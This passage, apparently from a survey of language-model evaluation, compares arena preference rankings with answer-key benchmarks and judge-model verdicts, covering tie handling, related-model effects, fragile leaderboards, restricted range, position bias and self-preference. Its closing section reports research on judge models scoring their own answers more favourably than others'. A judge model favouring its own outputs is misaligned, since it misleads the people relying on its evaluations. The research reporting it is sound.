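The way ties are counted affects the order of the models much less than the gaps between their scores. Ties made up about a quarter of the leading models' votes in mid-November 2026. When Arena left them out, the gap between first and tenth place grew from 29 points to 36, but the first eight models kept their places. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) dropped ties from three public datasets, including one from Chatbot Arena, and the rankings did not change.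 In a fourth dataset, with 45 models, two pairs swapped places.

### Similar models

The assumption that odds multiply fails most clearly for closely related models. Bakshi and colleagues analysed 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, cast from April 2023 to August 2024. Before looking at the votes, they labelled each pair of models as versions of one model, different sizes from one generation, other models from the same laboratory, or unrelated. Excluding ties, they then estimated how much to stretch the rating gap for each kind of pair to match the votes.

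| Relation | Stretch in the rating gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 |
| Sizes from one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 |
| Same laboratory | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 |
| Unrelated | 1 (the reference) | |

Multiplying the rating gap between two models by 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and 70% to 76%. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, compared with the 60.3% predicted from their results against other models.

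A likely explanation is that related models share much of their style. A voter comparing answers from two unrelated models may choose the weaker one because she prefers its tone or layout. When the tone and layout are nearly the same, the remaining differences decide the vote, and the better model wins more consistently. Voters also called more ties between versions of one model (44%, against 35% for unrelated models), as expected if many of the answers were almost interchangeable. In a second set of votes, from 2025, similar wording predicted the effect so well that knowing whether the models were related added little. This was not true of votes from mid-2024, so similar wording may be only part of the cause.

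The effect was weaker in the 2025 votes, where the stretch for versions of one model was 1.24, though that figure is uncertain because the sample was smaller. In the original log, the stretch also falls to 1.19 if ties count as half a win, as they do in Arena's own ratings.

Correcting for family relations between models barely changes the leaderboard, because about 89% of the votes are between unrelated models. The corrected and uncorrected orders had a rank correlation of 0.9999, and no model's rating moved by more than 8 points. The correction matters more to a developer who wants to know how often users will prefer a new version to the old one, because the published ratings make the two look more evenly matched than they are. Votes that compare the two versions directly avoid this problem, and in simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 such votes were enough to estimate the win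 rate with a typical error of 3 points.

### How a few votes can change the leader

When two models are nearly level, very few votes can decide which comes first. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the fewest votes they could remove to change the leader. In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In both of the removed votes, the same version had lost to a much weaker model, one ranked 43rd and the other 45th.

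Such losses matter so much because of the fitting condition. Suppose the formula gives a model a 95% chance of winning a vote that it then loses. Deleting that vote lowers the model's predicted wins by 0.95 and leaves its actual wins unchanged, so its rating has to rise until the two match again. Deleting a loss to an equal opponent lowers predicted wins by only 0.5. The surprising loss therefore counts for nearly twice as much, and it may come from a careless click or an unusual prompt.

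Confidence intervals do not fully protect against this sensitivity. When Huang and colleagues used Arena's older rule of shared ranks, removing 29 of the 57,477 votes still changed which models were in joint first place. The intervals measure variation from random sampling, but the researchers looked for the votes whose removal would change the ranking most. When they instead removed 1% of the votes at random (about 575), the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials.

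Rankings based on small sets of votes are not always so fragile. Changing the leader on MT-Bench, a set of 80 prepared questions with expert raters, required removing 92 of its 3,355 human votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that expert raters and careful questions made it more robust. But MT-Bench also covered only six models, and rankings are harder to overturn when the leading models are further apart. Rankings that don't rely on human votes can also be sensitive. When a judge model replaced people, removing 9 of 49,938 Chatbot Arena votes changed the leader, and in a record of 109,892 professional basketball games, removing 17 changed the top team. The two GPT-4 versions were effectively tied, but one had to be listed first.

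### How much disagreement can come from the calculation

The Bradley-Terry calculation would not by itself make a preference ranking differ from a benchmark ranking. Suppose voters cared only about correctness, and model A answers 80 of 100 questions correctly while model B answers 70. If both are right on 60, A alone is right on 20 and B alone is right on 10. Voters would choose A 20 times, choose B 10 times, and call the other 70 ties. If the number of questions both got right were different, these counts would change, but A would still have 10 more wins than B, because questions that both get right or both get wrong produce ties. If ties counted as half a win for each model and every pair were compared on the same questions, the Bradley-Terry ranking would match the ranking by accuracy.

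Real rankings also contain sampling error, which can explain a good deal of the disagreement among the top models. In Arena's top ten in mid-November 2026, the confidence intervals overlapped for 29 of the 45 pairs. If the order within each of those pairs were random, the ranking would have a Kendall distance of about 32% from the true order of the ten. This estimate is pessimistic because many models with overlapping intervals probably do differ.

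Sampling error in the votes has little effect on the ranking as a whole. A typical rank spread covered about 30 places out of more than 400, so roughly 7% of pairs were unresolved. Even if those pairs were ordered at random, the Kendall distance would be under 4%. The rules for ties and related models add very little. The third model on Arena's list had a spread from 1st to 8th, so a benchmark that ranks it eighth may be consistent with the votes, but sampling error and the ranking calculation are unlikely to explain a rank of sixtieth.

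## How closely answer-key benchmarks follow preference rankings

An answer-key benchmark scores a model by the share of its answers that match the key. A program can check multiple-choice answers, but when the answers are numbers or short phrases, a judge model often compares them with the key. For programming tasks, the key is usually a set of tests that the code must pass.

The scoring rule can change how a benchmark ranks models. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, lets models decline to answer, and one common score is the share correct among the questions a model attempted. Suppose model A attempts 40 of 100 questions and gets 20 right, while model B attempts all 100 and gets 40 right. A leads by 50% to 40% on that score, but B leads by 40% to 20% if declining counts as a failure. This matters in practice because Claude models declined 36% to 62% of the questions when Remeli and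 Hardt ran the test. A person might welcome an honest "I don't know" or find it useless, so neither rule is sure to match preferences.

### Choosing the answer that looks correct

If voters judged only correctness, pairwise comparisons would in theory reproduce the accuracy ranking. Remeli and Hardt tested how closely this holds for real models, using judge models as the voters. They used five benchmarks and removed the options from the multiple-choice questions, because a judge would have nothing to compare if each answer were a single letter. They left out questions that make no sense without options, such as picking the odd one out. The judge saw two models' answers to the same question, without the answer key, and chose the one it was more confident was correct. Remeli and Hardt then used the Bradley-Terry model to turn these choices into a ranking.

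The results below are for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, as the judge.

| Benchmark | Content | Models | Kendall's τ with accuracy | Pairs out of order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Hard questions in many subjects | 12 | 0.88 | 6% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 27 | 0.85 | 7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Varied reasoning tasks | 13 | 0.85 | 8% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 10 | 0.82 | 9% |
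| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 11 | 0.56 | 20–22% |

The paper's headline result is a Spearman correlation "consistently above 0.9", but this cannot hold for SimpleQA. The paper reports a distance of 20% on that benchmark, meaning a fifth of the model pairs are out of order, while its τ of 0.56 implies 22%. With 11 models, even the lower figure limits Spearman's correlation to about 0.87.

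The likely reason is that the judge, gpt-oss-20b, didn't know the facts. It got 4.9% right when it took the SimpleQA test itself. OpenAI's o3, which got 59.3%, produced a ranking with a τ of 0.82, or about 9% of pairs out of order. Microsoft's phi-4, which got 4.5%, produced one with a τ of 0.16, little better than a random order. Weak judges usually ranked models better by comparing answers than by marking each answer right or wrong, which put 38% of pairs out of order when gpt-oss-20b was the judge. But a ranking of models by factual knowledge still depended heavily on what the judge knew, and human voters have the same difficulty when they ask about unfamiliar subjects.

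In nearly 58% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness could not decide the choice. A ranking based on those comparisons alone still correlated with accuracy (τ = 0.68). Remeli and Hardt traced part of this to a fault they call echo, in which a model keeps writing after finishing its answer, repeating itself or inventing new questions. On BIG-Bench Hard, they found echo in 98% of answers from the small model Qwen3-0.6B and in none from GPT-4o.

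Echo was added to answers that had none to test whether it affected the judge, o3. In 500 pairs, o3 originally chose the first answer 65% of the time. This fell to 29% when echo was added to the first answer and rose to 81% when it was added to the second. In pairs where exactly one answer was correct, adding echo made no clear difference. The judge was therefore penalizing a visible flaw that happened to be more common in less accurate models. Leading models rarely make such an obvious mistake, so echo would probably do little to distinguish them.

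The judges were models instructed to look for correctness, and every question had a right answer, so human taste played no part. An arena voter may have asked for a poem, which has no right answer. Remeli and Hardt show that choices between pairs of answers can recover an accuracy ranking when the chooser is trying to find the accurate answer. Their experiment did not test whether people try to do this and succeed.

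The choice of models also made agreement easier. For most of the benchmarks, the candidates ranged from Qwen3-0.6B to Claude Opus 4, and the researchers dropped models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's. This filter removed the most models on GSM8K. Restoring them raised the number of models from 27 to 41 but lowered τ only from 0.85 to 0.82, so the filter was not the main cause of the high agreement. The wide range of models may matter more.

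### People's ratings of chatbots and voice assistants

*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) used human raters, but it covered only four sizes of Meta's Llama 2 chat model, from 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). The researchers paid 2,104 people to compare the models' answers with those of GPT-3.5 on 11,291 single prompts and 2,081 longer conversations. At least three people judged each comparison. Many of the prompts were everyday requests, such as how to make minestrone soup or how to make a complaint about parking sound kinder.

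The researchers then compared average ratings with scores on 160 benchmarks and parts of benchmarks, and most of these scores correlated strongly with the ratings. The clearest exceptions were safety and prompts meant to provoke harmful or dishonest answers, where models with higher benchmark scores tended to get lower ratings. For help with language and for open question answering, most benchmarks had no clear relation to the ratings.

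The study by Schaeffer and colleagues is good evidence that larger versions of Llama 2 did better both on exams and with raters, but weak evidence about rival models from different companies. It covered only four models, which differed mainly in size, and any two scores that rise with size will correlate with each other. Four models can be ordered in only 24 ways, so a benchmark with no connection to preferences has one chance in 24 of matching the raters' order exactly. Among 160 such benchmarks, about seven would do so. Schaeffer and colleagues found that three underlying dimensions were enough to describe all the correlations, but with four models there can never be more than three. They also predicted each model's ratings fairly well from the other three, using about 150 benchmark scores, but they warn against reading too much into this.

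A study of voice assistants had more varied models. Gan, Held and Yang (2026), in *Putting HUMANS first*, recruited Americans for 776 ten-minute spoken conversations, each with one of seven models. Some participants chatted freely, while others had a goal, such as booking a flight. Afterwards they rated their satisfaction from 1 to 6. The researchers compared the average ratings with a benchmark score covering 40 audio tasks and about 16,000 examples:

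| Model | Average satisfaction | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o audio | 4.98 | 0.575 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.66 | 0.589 |
| GPT-4o mini with separate speech software | 4.51 | 0.498 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 4.21 | 0.575 |
| Voxtral Small | 3.98 | 0.507 |
| GPT-4o mini audio | 3.69 | 0.466 |
| Ultravox | 3.34 | 0.384 |

Newer models have since replaced most of these. The two columns have a Pearson correlation of 0.85, where 1 would mean the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. Of the 21 pairs of models, three are in opposite orders in the two columns and one ties on the benchmark. Two of the reversals involve GPT-4o mini with separate speech software, which users rated above Qwen3-Omni and Voxtral although both scored higher on the benchmark.

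Participants' comments suggest what the benchmark missed. Among dissatisfied users, 42.8% complained of robotic speech and 17.2% of long-winded answers, but only 8.7% of poor speech recognition. Qwen3-Omni drew more complaints than average about long answers. Across conversations, however, satisfaction correlated more strongly with whether the assistant helped with the task (0.78) than with how natural it sounded (0.63).

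Gan and colleagues also weighted 100 selected benchmark questions to predict users' satisfaction, and report a correlation of 0.98. However, each calculation included the six models used to set the weights and only one that was not. The correlation is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would predict satisfaction with a new model.

### Restricted range

Leaving out Ultravox, which came last on both measures, lowers the correlation in the voice study from 0.85 to 0.72. This effect, already seen in the Khmer writing benchmark, is called restricted range. A correlation usually falls when the models are closer together, even if the measurements are just as accurate.

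An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an arena and a benchmark each rank 20 models. They agree on which models make up the top ten and on the exact order of the bottom ten, but their orders within the top ten are unrelated. For two unrelated orders of ten models, the squared rank differences add up to 165 on average. The bottom ten add nothing, so for the whole list

ρ = 1 − (6 × 165) / (20 × 399) = 0.88.

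Suppose a benchmark and a preference ranking agree on the order of the bottom ten of 20 models, but their orders for the top ten are unrelated. Their rank correlation (ρ) would be 0.88, yet the benchmark wouldn't show which of the top ten people prefer. If the orders within the bottom ten were unrelated too, ρ would still be 0.75, because both rankings would place the same models in the top half. In a list of 100 models where only the top ten were in unrelated orders, ρ would be 0.999.

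Current models show the same pattern. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) lists October 2026 figures for 17 models on two scales. One is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of agent tasks, coding, science and general knowledge. The other is the Arena text rating with style control, an adjustment for features such as length and formatting. Over all 17 models, the Spearman correlation between them is 0.69, and a quarter of the pairs are in opposite orders. Among the ten models with the highest index scores, the correlation is 0.42. Among the top six, it is 0.03:

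| Model | Capability index | Arena rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 57.6 | 1,509 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56.0 | 1,478 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53.4 | 1,503 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 52.7 | 1,476 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 52.6 | 1,517 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 51.8 | 1,480 |

A correlation across six models is very imprecise, and the index scores come from each model's highest reasoning setting, which Arena's voters may not have seen. The gaps in preference are also modest. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra are level on the index and 41 points apart on Arena, so voters would choose Gemini in about 56% of decisive votes. Even so, a customer looking for the model users like would do about as well choosing one of these six at random as choosing by the index.

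The effect also appears outside exams. *JudgeArena* (2026), a toolkit for evaluation by judge models, tested how well judges reproduced the human ranking of the 20 models with the most Arena votes. Its rank correlations were lower than those in earlier work, which the paper attributes to the models being stronger and much closer together.

### Arena ratings and capability indices

Correlations between benchmarks provide a baseline for judging how closely a benchmark follows a preference ranking. The research group Epoch AI calculated rank correlations for every pair in a set of well-known benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. These values depend on the range of models tested. One benchmark in the set covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5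 (2025), a range so wide that almost any test would put them in roughly the right order. Another covers only models released since December 2024.

In 2026, comparisons of arenas with capability indices gave correlations close to that yardstick. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.75 between the Artificial Analysis index and Arena ratings over 20 models. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.72 between Compar:IA, a French arena, and Epoch AI's capability index over 38 models. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) used average scores for answers given on Arena instead of ratings based on votes, and found a correlation of 0.66 with a benchmark index over 106 models.

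An arena appears to differ from answer-key benchmarks more than they differ from each other. The yardstick of 0.73 is too low to show this, because it comes from pairs of single benchmarks, each with its own errors and peculiarities. An index averages over many benchmarks, which cancels many of these, so a typical benchmark should agree more closely with an index than with another benchmark. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between its index and the individual benchmarks. That figure is somewhat too high as a standard for arenas, because the benchmarks are inputs to the index, while Epoch AI leaves out arena ratings because they do not run from 0 to 1. *AI Revealed Preferences* offers a fairer comparison on largely the same models. The Artificial Analysis index had a correlation of 0.97 with GPQA Diamond and 0.75 with Arena.

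Preference rankings therefore seem to differ from answer-key benchmarks more than most of those benchmarks differ from each other. They are still within the range of ordinary benchmarks, since the least typical benchmark in Epoch AI's set had a correlation of only 0.46 with the index.

Benchmark scores and preference rankings can differ widely for particular models. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.2 an index score of 153.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 146.2, although the uncertainty ranges just overlap. That difference is larger than the one between GPT-5.2 and its successor, GPT-5.5, which scored 158.6. But on 22 November 2026, Arena placed Gemini 2.5 Pro 95th, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o 101st, and GPT-5.2 108th. An earlier version of GPT-4o, from November 2024, had an index score of only 129.3. Places this close together on Arena's list may reflect only sampling error, so voters did not necessarily prefer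 the older models. But they rated the three about equally, even though GPT-5.2 was far ahead on benchmarks.

### Exam questions and everyday requests

Part of the explanation may be that people seldom ask an arena exam-style questions. Arena presents its main text ranking as a guide to which model is best at "everyday chat", whereas GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions. If two models both give a good soup recipe, one model's lead in physics will not affect the vote.

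Suppose model A handles 90% of hard requests and 95% of easy ones well, while model B handles 60% and 97%. A leads by 30 percentage points on an exam made up of hard questions. On an arena where only 5% of prompts are hard, B comes out slightly ahead, handling 95.15% of prompts well compared with A's 94.75%. The two rankings could therefore be opposite even if the arena's voters judged responses by the same standard as the exam's answer key.

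Programming offers a way to examine this, because people write code in very different settings. For *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built an extension for a popular code editor that suggests how to continue or fill in a programmer's code. It showed two suggestions from different models, one above the other in random order. Programmers could accept either one with a keyboard shortcut, or ignore both and keep typing. Each acceptance counted as a vote and, unlike a vote in a chat window, put the chosen code straight into the programmer's own work.

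Over three months, 1,642 people cast 11,604 votes on ten models, typically after about seven seconds. The resulting ranking had Spearman correlations between −0.15 and 0.10 with three coding benchmarks. Its correlation was 0.48 with Chatbot Arena's general ranking and 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking.

Coding benchmarks could still help predict what programmers like, despite these results. With ten models or fewer, two unrelated rankings often have a correlation of 0.3 in either direction, so values near zero are compatible with a moderate relationship. The narrow range of models may also have lowered the correlations. All ten were leading models of late 2024 or their smaller relatives, and five had similar ratings.

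The benchmark tasks differed greatly from those of the extension's users. The three benchmarks used one programming language each, while the users worked in 103. Half of the code contexts in the editor were longer than about 1,600 characters, and one in twenty exceeded 18,000. In the benchmarks, the length exceeded by one input in twenty was between 1,900 and 3,900 characters. Algorithm problems, which are common in coding benchmarks, made up only 18% of the users' tasks.

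Chi and colleagues tested which of these differences mattered by splitting the votes in several ways and counting how often one model's win rate against another changed by more than 16.6 percentage points. Ten models give 90 such win rates, counting each pair from both sides.

| Comparison | Large changes out of 90 |
|---|---|
| Web application work against algorithm problems | 28 |
| Longest fifth of code contexts against shortest fifth | 16 |
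| Filling a gap in code against continuing it | 14 |
| Other programming languages against Python | 6 |

Some of these changes must be noise, because each pair of models had only about 260 votes before any split. But noise alone would not easily explain why the kind of task had so much more effect than the programming language. Smaller models, such as GPT-4o mini, tended to do better on the benchmarks than in the editor. The researchers suspect that such models were trained too heavily on competition problems, though they did not test this directly.

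Another possible explanation is that models may have lost votes for inserting code clumsily, even when they understood the problem. A suggestion in an editor has to fit between existing lines, and chat models often repeated code that was already there or got the layout wrong. On a test of filling gaps in code, Llama 3.1 70B succeeded 7.4% of the time with a standard prompt and 49% with one the researchers designed to prevent these errors. Clumsy insertion probably wasn't the main cause, since models specially trained to fill gaps had no noticeable advantage on those tasks.

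Human votes on code also differed between Chatbot Arena and the code editor. Only 40% of the coding prompts on Chatbot Arena included code, and 2.6% asked the model to fill a gap in it, whereas most tasks in the editor were gap-filling. Chat users often wanted an explanation or a command. The two coding rankings had a correlation of 0.62 although both were based on people's choices, which suggests that the mix of tasks can change models' ranks considerably even without an answer key.

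## How closely judge models follow human votes

Most everyday requests have no answer key, but a judge model can read two answers and choose one, as a voter does. It costs far less than human raters, so many rankings of how well models chat contain no human votes. Such rankings are quality scores, but their makers usually justify them by showing that the rankings match users' preferences.

### From a verdict to a score

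*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) sets out the usual procedure. Researchers give the judge model a question and two answers from unnamed models, ask it which is better or whether they tie, then repeat the comparison with the answers in the opposite order. An answer wins if the judge chooses it both times, and the comparison counts as a tie if the choice changes. A model's score is its win rate over all the questions, or a Bradley-Terry rating fitted to the verdicts. The judge can also grade each answer alone, which takes far fewer verdicts when there are many models. For twenty models, comparing every pair in both orders takes 380 verdicts per question, while grading takes 20.

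Zheng and colleagues tested the method on MT-Bench, where each question has a follow-up. GPT-4 agreed with expert raters on 85% of comparisons, while two raters agreed with each other on 81%. These figures exclude ties, which include comparisons where GPT-4 changed its choice when the order of the answers changed. Excluding ties removed more than a third of the votes. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. Agreement ranged from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones.

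Two later benchmarks need fewer comparisons because they compare every model with one fixed opponent. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge such as GPT-4 prefers a model's answers to the opponent's. Across 38 models, its Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.94, or 0.98 after a correction for length (*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, 2024). Arena-Hard uses 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena (*Replacing Judges with Juries*, 2024), and its judge writes its own answer before comparing the other two (*JudgeBench*, 2024). Arena-Hard's own paper, *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), reports 98.6% agreement with Chatbot Arena's rankings, at $20 per evaluation.

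### Single votes and whole rankings

The 85% for MT-Bench measures agreement on single comparisons, while the figures for AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure agreement on the order of the models. One can be low when the other is high. Suppose people prefer model A to model B in 60 of 100 comparisons, and a judge disagrees with them in 30. The judge agrees with people 70% of the time, but which model it prefers overall depends on how many of those 30 are comparisons in which people chose A.

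| Judge's errors | A's wins given to B | B's wins given to A | Judge's result, A–B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 18 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 54–46 |
| Favouring B | 25 of 60 | 5 of 40 | 40–60 |

Random errors reverse the same share of each model's wins. If people choose A with probability p and the judge matches any vote with probability a, the judge chooses A with probability

q = ap + (1 − a)(1 − p),

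which can be rewritten as

q − ½ = (2a − 1)(p − ½).

With a = 0.7, every lead shrinks to 40% of its size, but none changes sign. B would still tie or lead by chance about one time in five over 100 comparisons, and less than one time in a hundred over 1,000. Given enough comparisons, the judge would therefore order models almost as people do, apart from those that are nearly tied. But if its errors favour B enough to put B ahead, more comparisons make the wrong order more certain.

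Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, had 12 judges rank 18 models and compared the rankings with Chatbot Arena's. On Arena-Hard's prompts, the Spearman correlation was 0.94 with GPT-4o as the judge, 0.93 with Llama 3.1 70B and 0.66 with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The correlation was lower for all 12 judges on AlpacaEval's prompts. For Qwen 2.5 72B it fell from 0.84 to 0.49, so the choice of prompts can matter as much as the choice of judge. Asking judges to rate how much better an answer was, on a five-point scale, usually gave a worse ranking than asking them to choose the better answer.

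The judges that best predicted individual human choices often did not produce the best model rankings, even on the same data. Agreement with human votes also fell sharply when models had similar ratings. With GPT-4o judging AlpacaEval's prompts, Kendall's τ fell by about 0.25 when Gao and colleagues kept only pairs of models within about 40 rating points of each other. They had already excluded pairs whose confidence intervals overlapped on Arena, so noise in the human votes is unlikely to explain the drop.

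Newer judges vary just as much. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five of them judge 4,000 Arena comparisons between nine models. The table shows kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, and the agreement between rankings.

| Judge | Kappa with single votes | Kendall's τ with the human ranking | Pairs out of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 of 36 |
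| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 of 36 |

The kappas are somewhat too low because Han and Kim dropped human ties but let judges declare ties, so every tie from a judge counted as a disagreement. Even so, Flash-Lite and Haiku predicted single votes poorly, but they ranked the models almost as voters did. The larger Claude models followed voters less closely than Haiku did, but their verdicts may be more accurate, since voters can be wrong.

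Some of the disagreement comes from noise in the votes. Han and Kim looked at 23 pairs of models where people preferred one model by at least 60 to 40. On 22 of them, 25 verdicts from Haiku or Flash-Lite were enough to identify the preferred model reliably. On eight of the pairs, it took at least 50 human votes to do the same. GPT-6 Luna failed to identify the preferred model reliably on 16 pairs, even with the largest samples tested.

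Researchers without human votes often check one judge against another company's model. This can catch some of a bad judge's errors, but two judges can share a mistake. Haiku and Flash-Lite each matched the human result on 22 of 23 pairs and were wrong about the same one, so combining them did not improve accuracy. Han and Kim also cite an Arena analysis of 1,460 votes from 2026. When all twelve judges chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Each comparison had only one vote, so it is impossible to tell how much of the disagreement came from a bias the judges shared and how much from unusual voters.

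### Figures and statistical checks in data science reports

In *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined which features of an answer people and judge models weigh differently. They built an arena where users upload a dataset and ask for an analysis. The user picks one model and the site picks another. Each model writes and runs code until it produces a full report, and the user votes without knowing which model wrote which report. Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models. Claude Opus 5 came first, 133 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last.

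Users could tick reasons for their choice, and did so for 1,751 votes. They chose "more complete" in 60.9% of these, "more accurate" in 48.5%, "better charts" in 31.8% and "faster" in 11.1%. Sun and colleagues also measured nine features of each analysis and estimated how each was associated with winning, controlling for the other features and for which models were competing. A one-standard-deviation advantage in the number of figures was associated with 1.68 times the odds of winning, compared with 1.59 times for running time and 1.58 times for the number of tables. Extra words and pages had no clear association with winning once the other features were included. These are correlations, and a model that draws more figures may also have done a more thorough analysis.

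Three judge models then voted on 500 of the same comparisons. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed with the human vote 66.2% of the time, MiMo V2.6 Pro 66.6% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 67.2%. The next table shows how often people and judges chose the report with each feature.

| Feature | People | Average judge | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| More figures | 69.7% | 56.7% | +13.0 |
| More pages | 68.9% | 57.6% | +11.3 |
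| Shorter running time | 37.4% | 31.1% | +6.3 |
| More generated files | 64.9% | 71.7% | −6.8 |
| More tool calls | 60.6% | 67.9% | −7.3 |

People and judges differed little over the number of words or tables. The judges' written explanations emphasized validation, consistent numbers and statistical support for the conclusions. In one comparison of survival analyses, the user chose the report with better charts, while all three judges chose the other report. Two of their explanations credited it with handling incomplete observations properly and not treating a non-significant difference as proof of no difference.

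The differences in the table may not be typical of the whole arena. Across all 2,038 votes, people chose the report with more figures 57.2% of the time and the one with more pages 50.4% of the time, well below the rates in the 500 comparisons.

In 37 comparisons, the three judge models agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. People chose the more correct report in 40.5% of these comparisons, while the judges chose it in 67.6% to 78.4%. This suggests that attractive charts can outweigh errors for users, but the evidence is weak because the sample is small and the judges themselves decided which report was more correct, which probably raised their percentages.

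The Spearman correlation between each judge's ranking of the 12 models and the human ranking was 0.64 for Sonnet 5.5, 0.54 for MiMo and 0.46 for Luna. The models averaged only 83 comparisons each, so some of this disagreement is noise. A rough calculation from the published win rates suggests that judges whose errors were random would have reached about 0.7 to 0.8. The lower correlations fit the evidence that the judges favoured different kinds of report, though with only 12 models, chance could explain much of the gap.

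### Literary analysis and code

Judge models can match human grades much more closely when both use the same detailed standard. For *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026), linguists, philosophers and literary scholars wrote 236 questions with ideal answers. One question asks for the double meaning of a joke. Experts graded the answers of 17 models from 0 to 2, and GPT-5.6 Sol used the same instructions to grade answers to reworded versions of the questions. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.99 and agreed on which model was better in 132 of 136 pairs.

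The wide range of models helped raise the correlation, since the experts' scores ran from under 3% to 72%. But leaving out the two weakest models, which had no training as assistants, lowered it only to 0.98. The ideal answers probably raised it too, because they showed the judge what to look for. With these answers, the experts were also grading against a standard instead of saying what they liked, so the result shows that a judge can reproduce human grading, which is easier than predicting preferences.

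The smaller judge Qwen3 14B had the same instructions and ideal answers but reached only 0.82. It ranked GPT-OSS 120B second, while the experts and Sol ranked it eleventh. In the question about the joke, a woman asks her friend where he got a phone number, and he pretends she means his shirt. GPT-OSS instead invented a story about a vinyl record. Qwen gave this answer full marks for explaining a double meaning, while Sol gave it zero.

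Judge models have more trouble matching people on matters of taste. For *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) collected 2,944 pairs of Python programs that solved the same problem but differed in one respect, such as how many comments they had or how they were divided into parts. Three experts from a pool of 73 rated each pair on a six-point scale, from strongly preferring one program to strongly preferring the other, and five models did the same. Most of the models chose the ends of the scale far more often than the experts did. GPT-5 mini's ratings were spread across the scale much like the experts' ratings, but its ratings of individual pairs were often far from theirs.

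On average, GPT-5 mini's ratings were 1.85 points from the mean of the three experts' ratings, while two experts differed by 1.74 points. This comparison makes the model look better than it is, because a rating is usually closer to the mean of several others than to any one of them. If ratings vary roughly normally, a fourth expert would be only about 1.4 points from the mean of the other three. But two people choosing points on the scale at random would differ by 1.94 on average, so the experts hardly agreed with each other and there was little shared preference for any judge to follow.

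### Position bias and self-preference

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. Zheng and colleagues measured it by having judges compare pairs of similar answers, both written by GPT-3.5 to the same question, in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46% and Claude v1 only 24%, because it chose the first answer in 75% of cases whatever the order. The five newer judges in Han and Kim's study were consistent in 78.5% to 89.4% of comparisons, but that test was easier because the answers came from different models.

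Position affected the judges' choices more on the Python programs, whose differences were matters of taste. GPT-5 mini chose the same program in both orders 63% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so only 35% of the time. Qwen3 8B never did, so its choices depended entirely on position.

Showing a judge the answers in both orders and counting changed verdicts as ties prevents position bias from favouring either model, but it produces more ties and does not make the judge agree with people. Opus 5.5 was the most consistent of Han and Kim's judges, yet it matched the human ranking less well than Haiku. Reversing the order also does not remove biases that judges share. For example, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.87 between judges' ratings of how wordy an answer is and its actual length, compared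 with 0.44 for human raters.

A judge model may also favour its own answers, which researchers call self-preference. In Zheng and colleagues' data, GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than human judges did, and Claude v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers thought the data too limited to prove self-preference, partly because the judges also favoured some other models.

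A judge model giving its own answers high scores is weak evidence of bias, because those answers may be better. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared the average scores that ten judges gave to their own answers and to others'. At the extremes, Kimi K2.6 scored its own answers 1.09 points higher than others', and a small Qwen model scored its own 0.90 points lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared in a controlled experiment.

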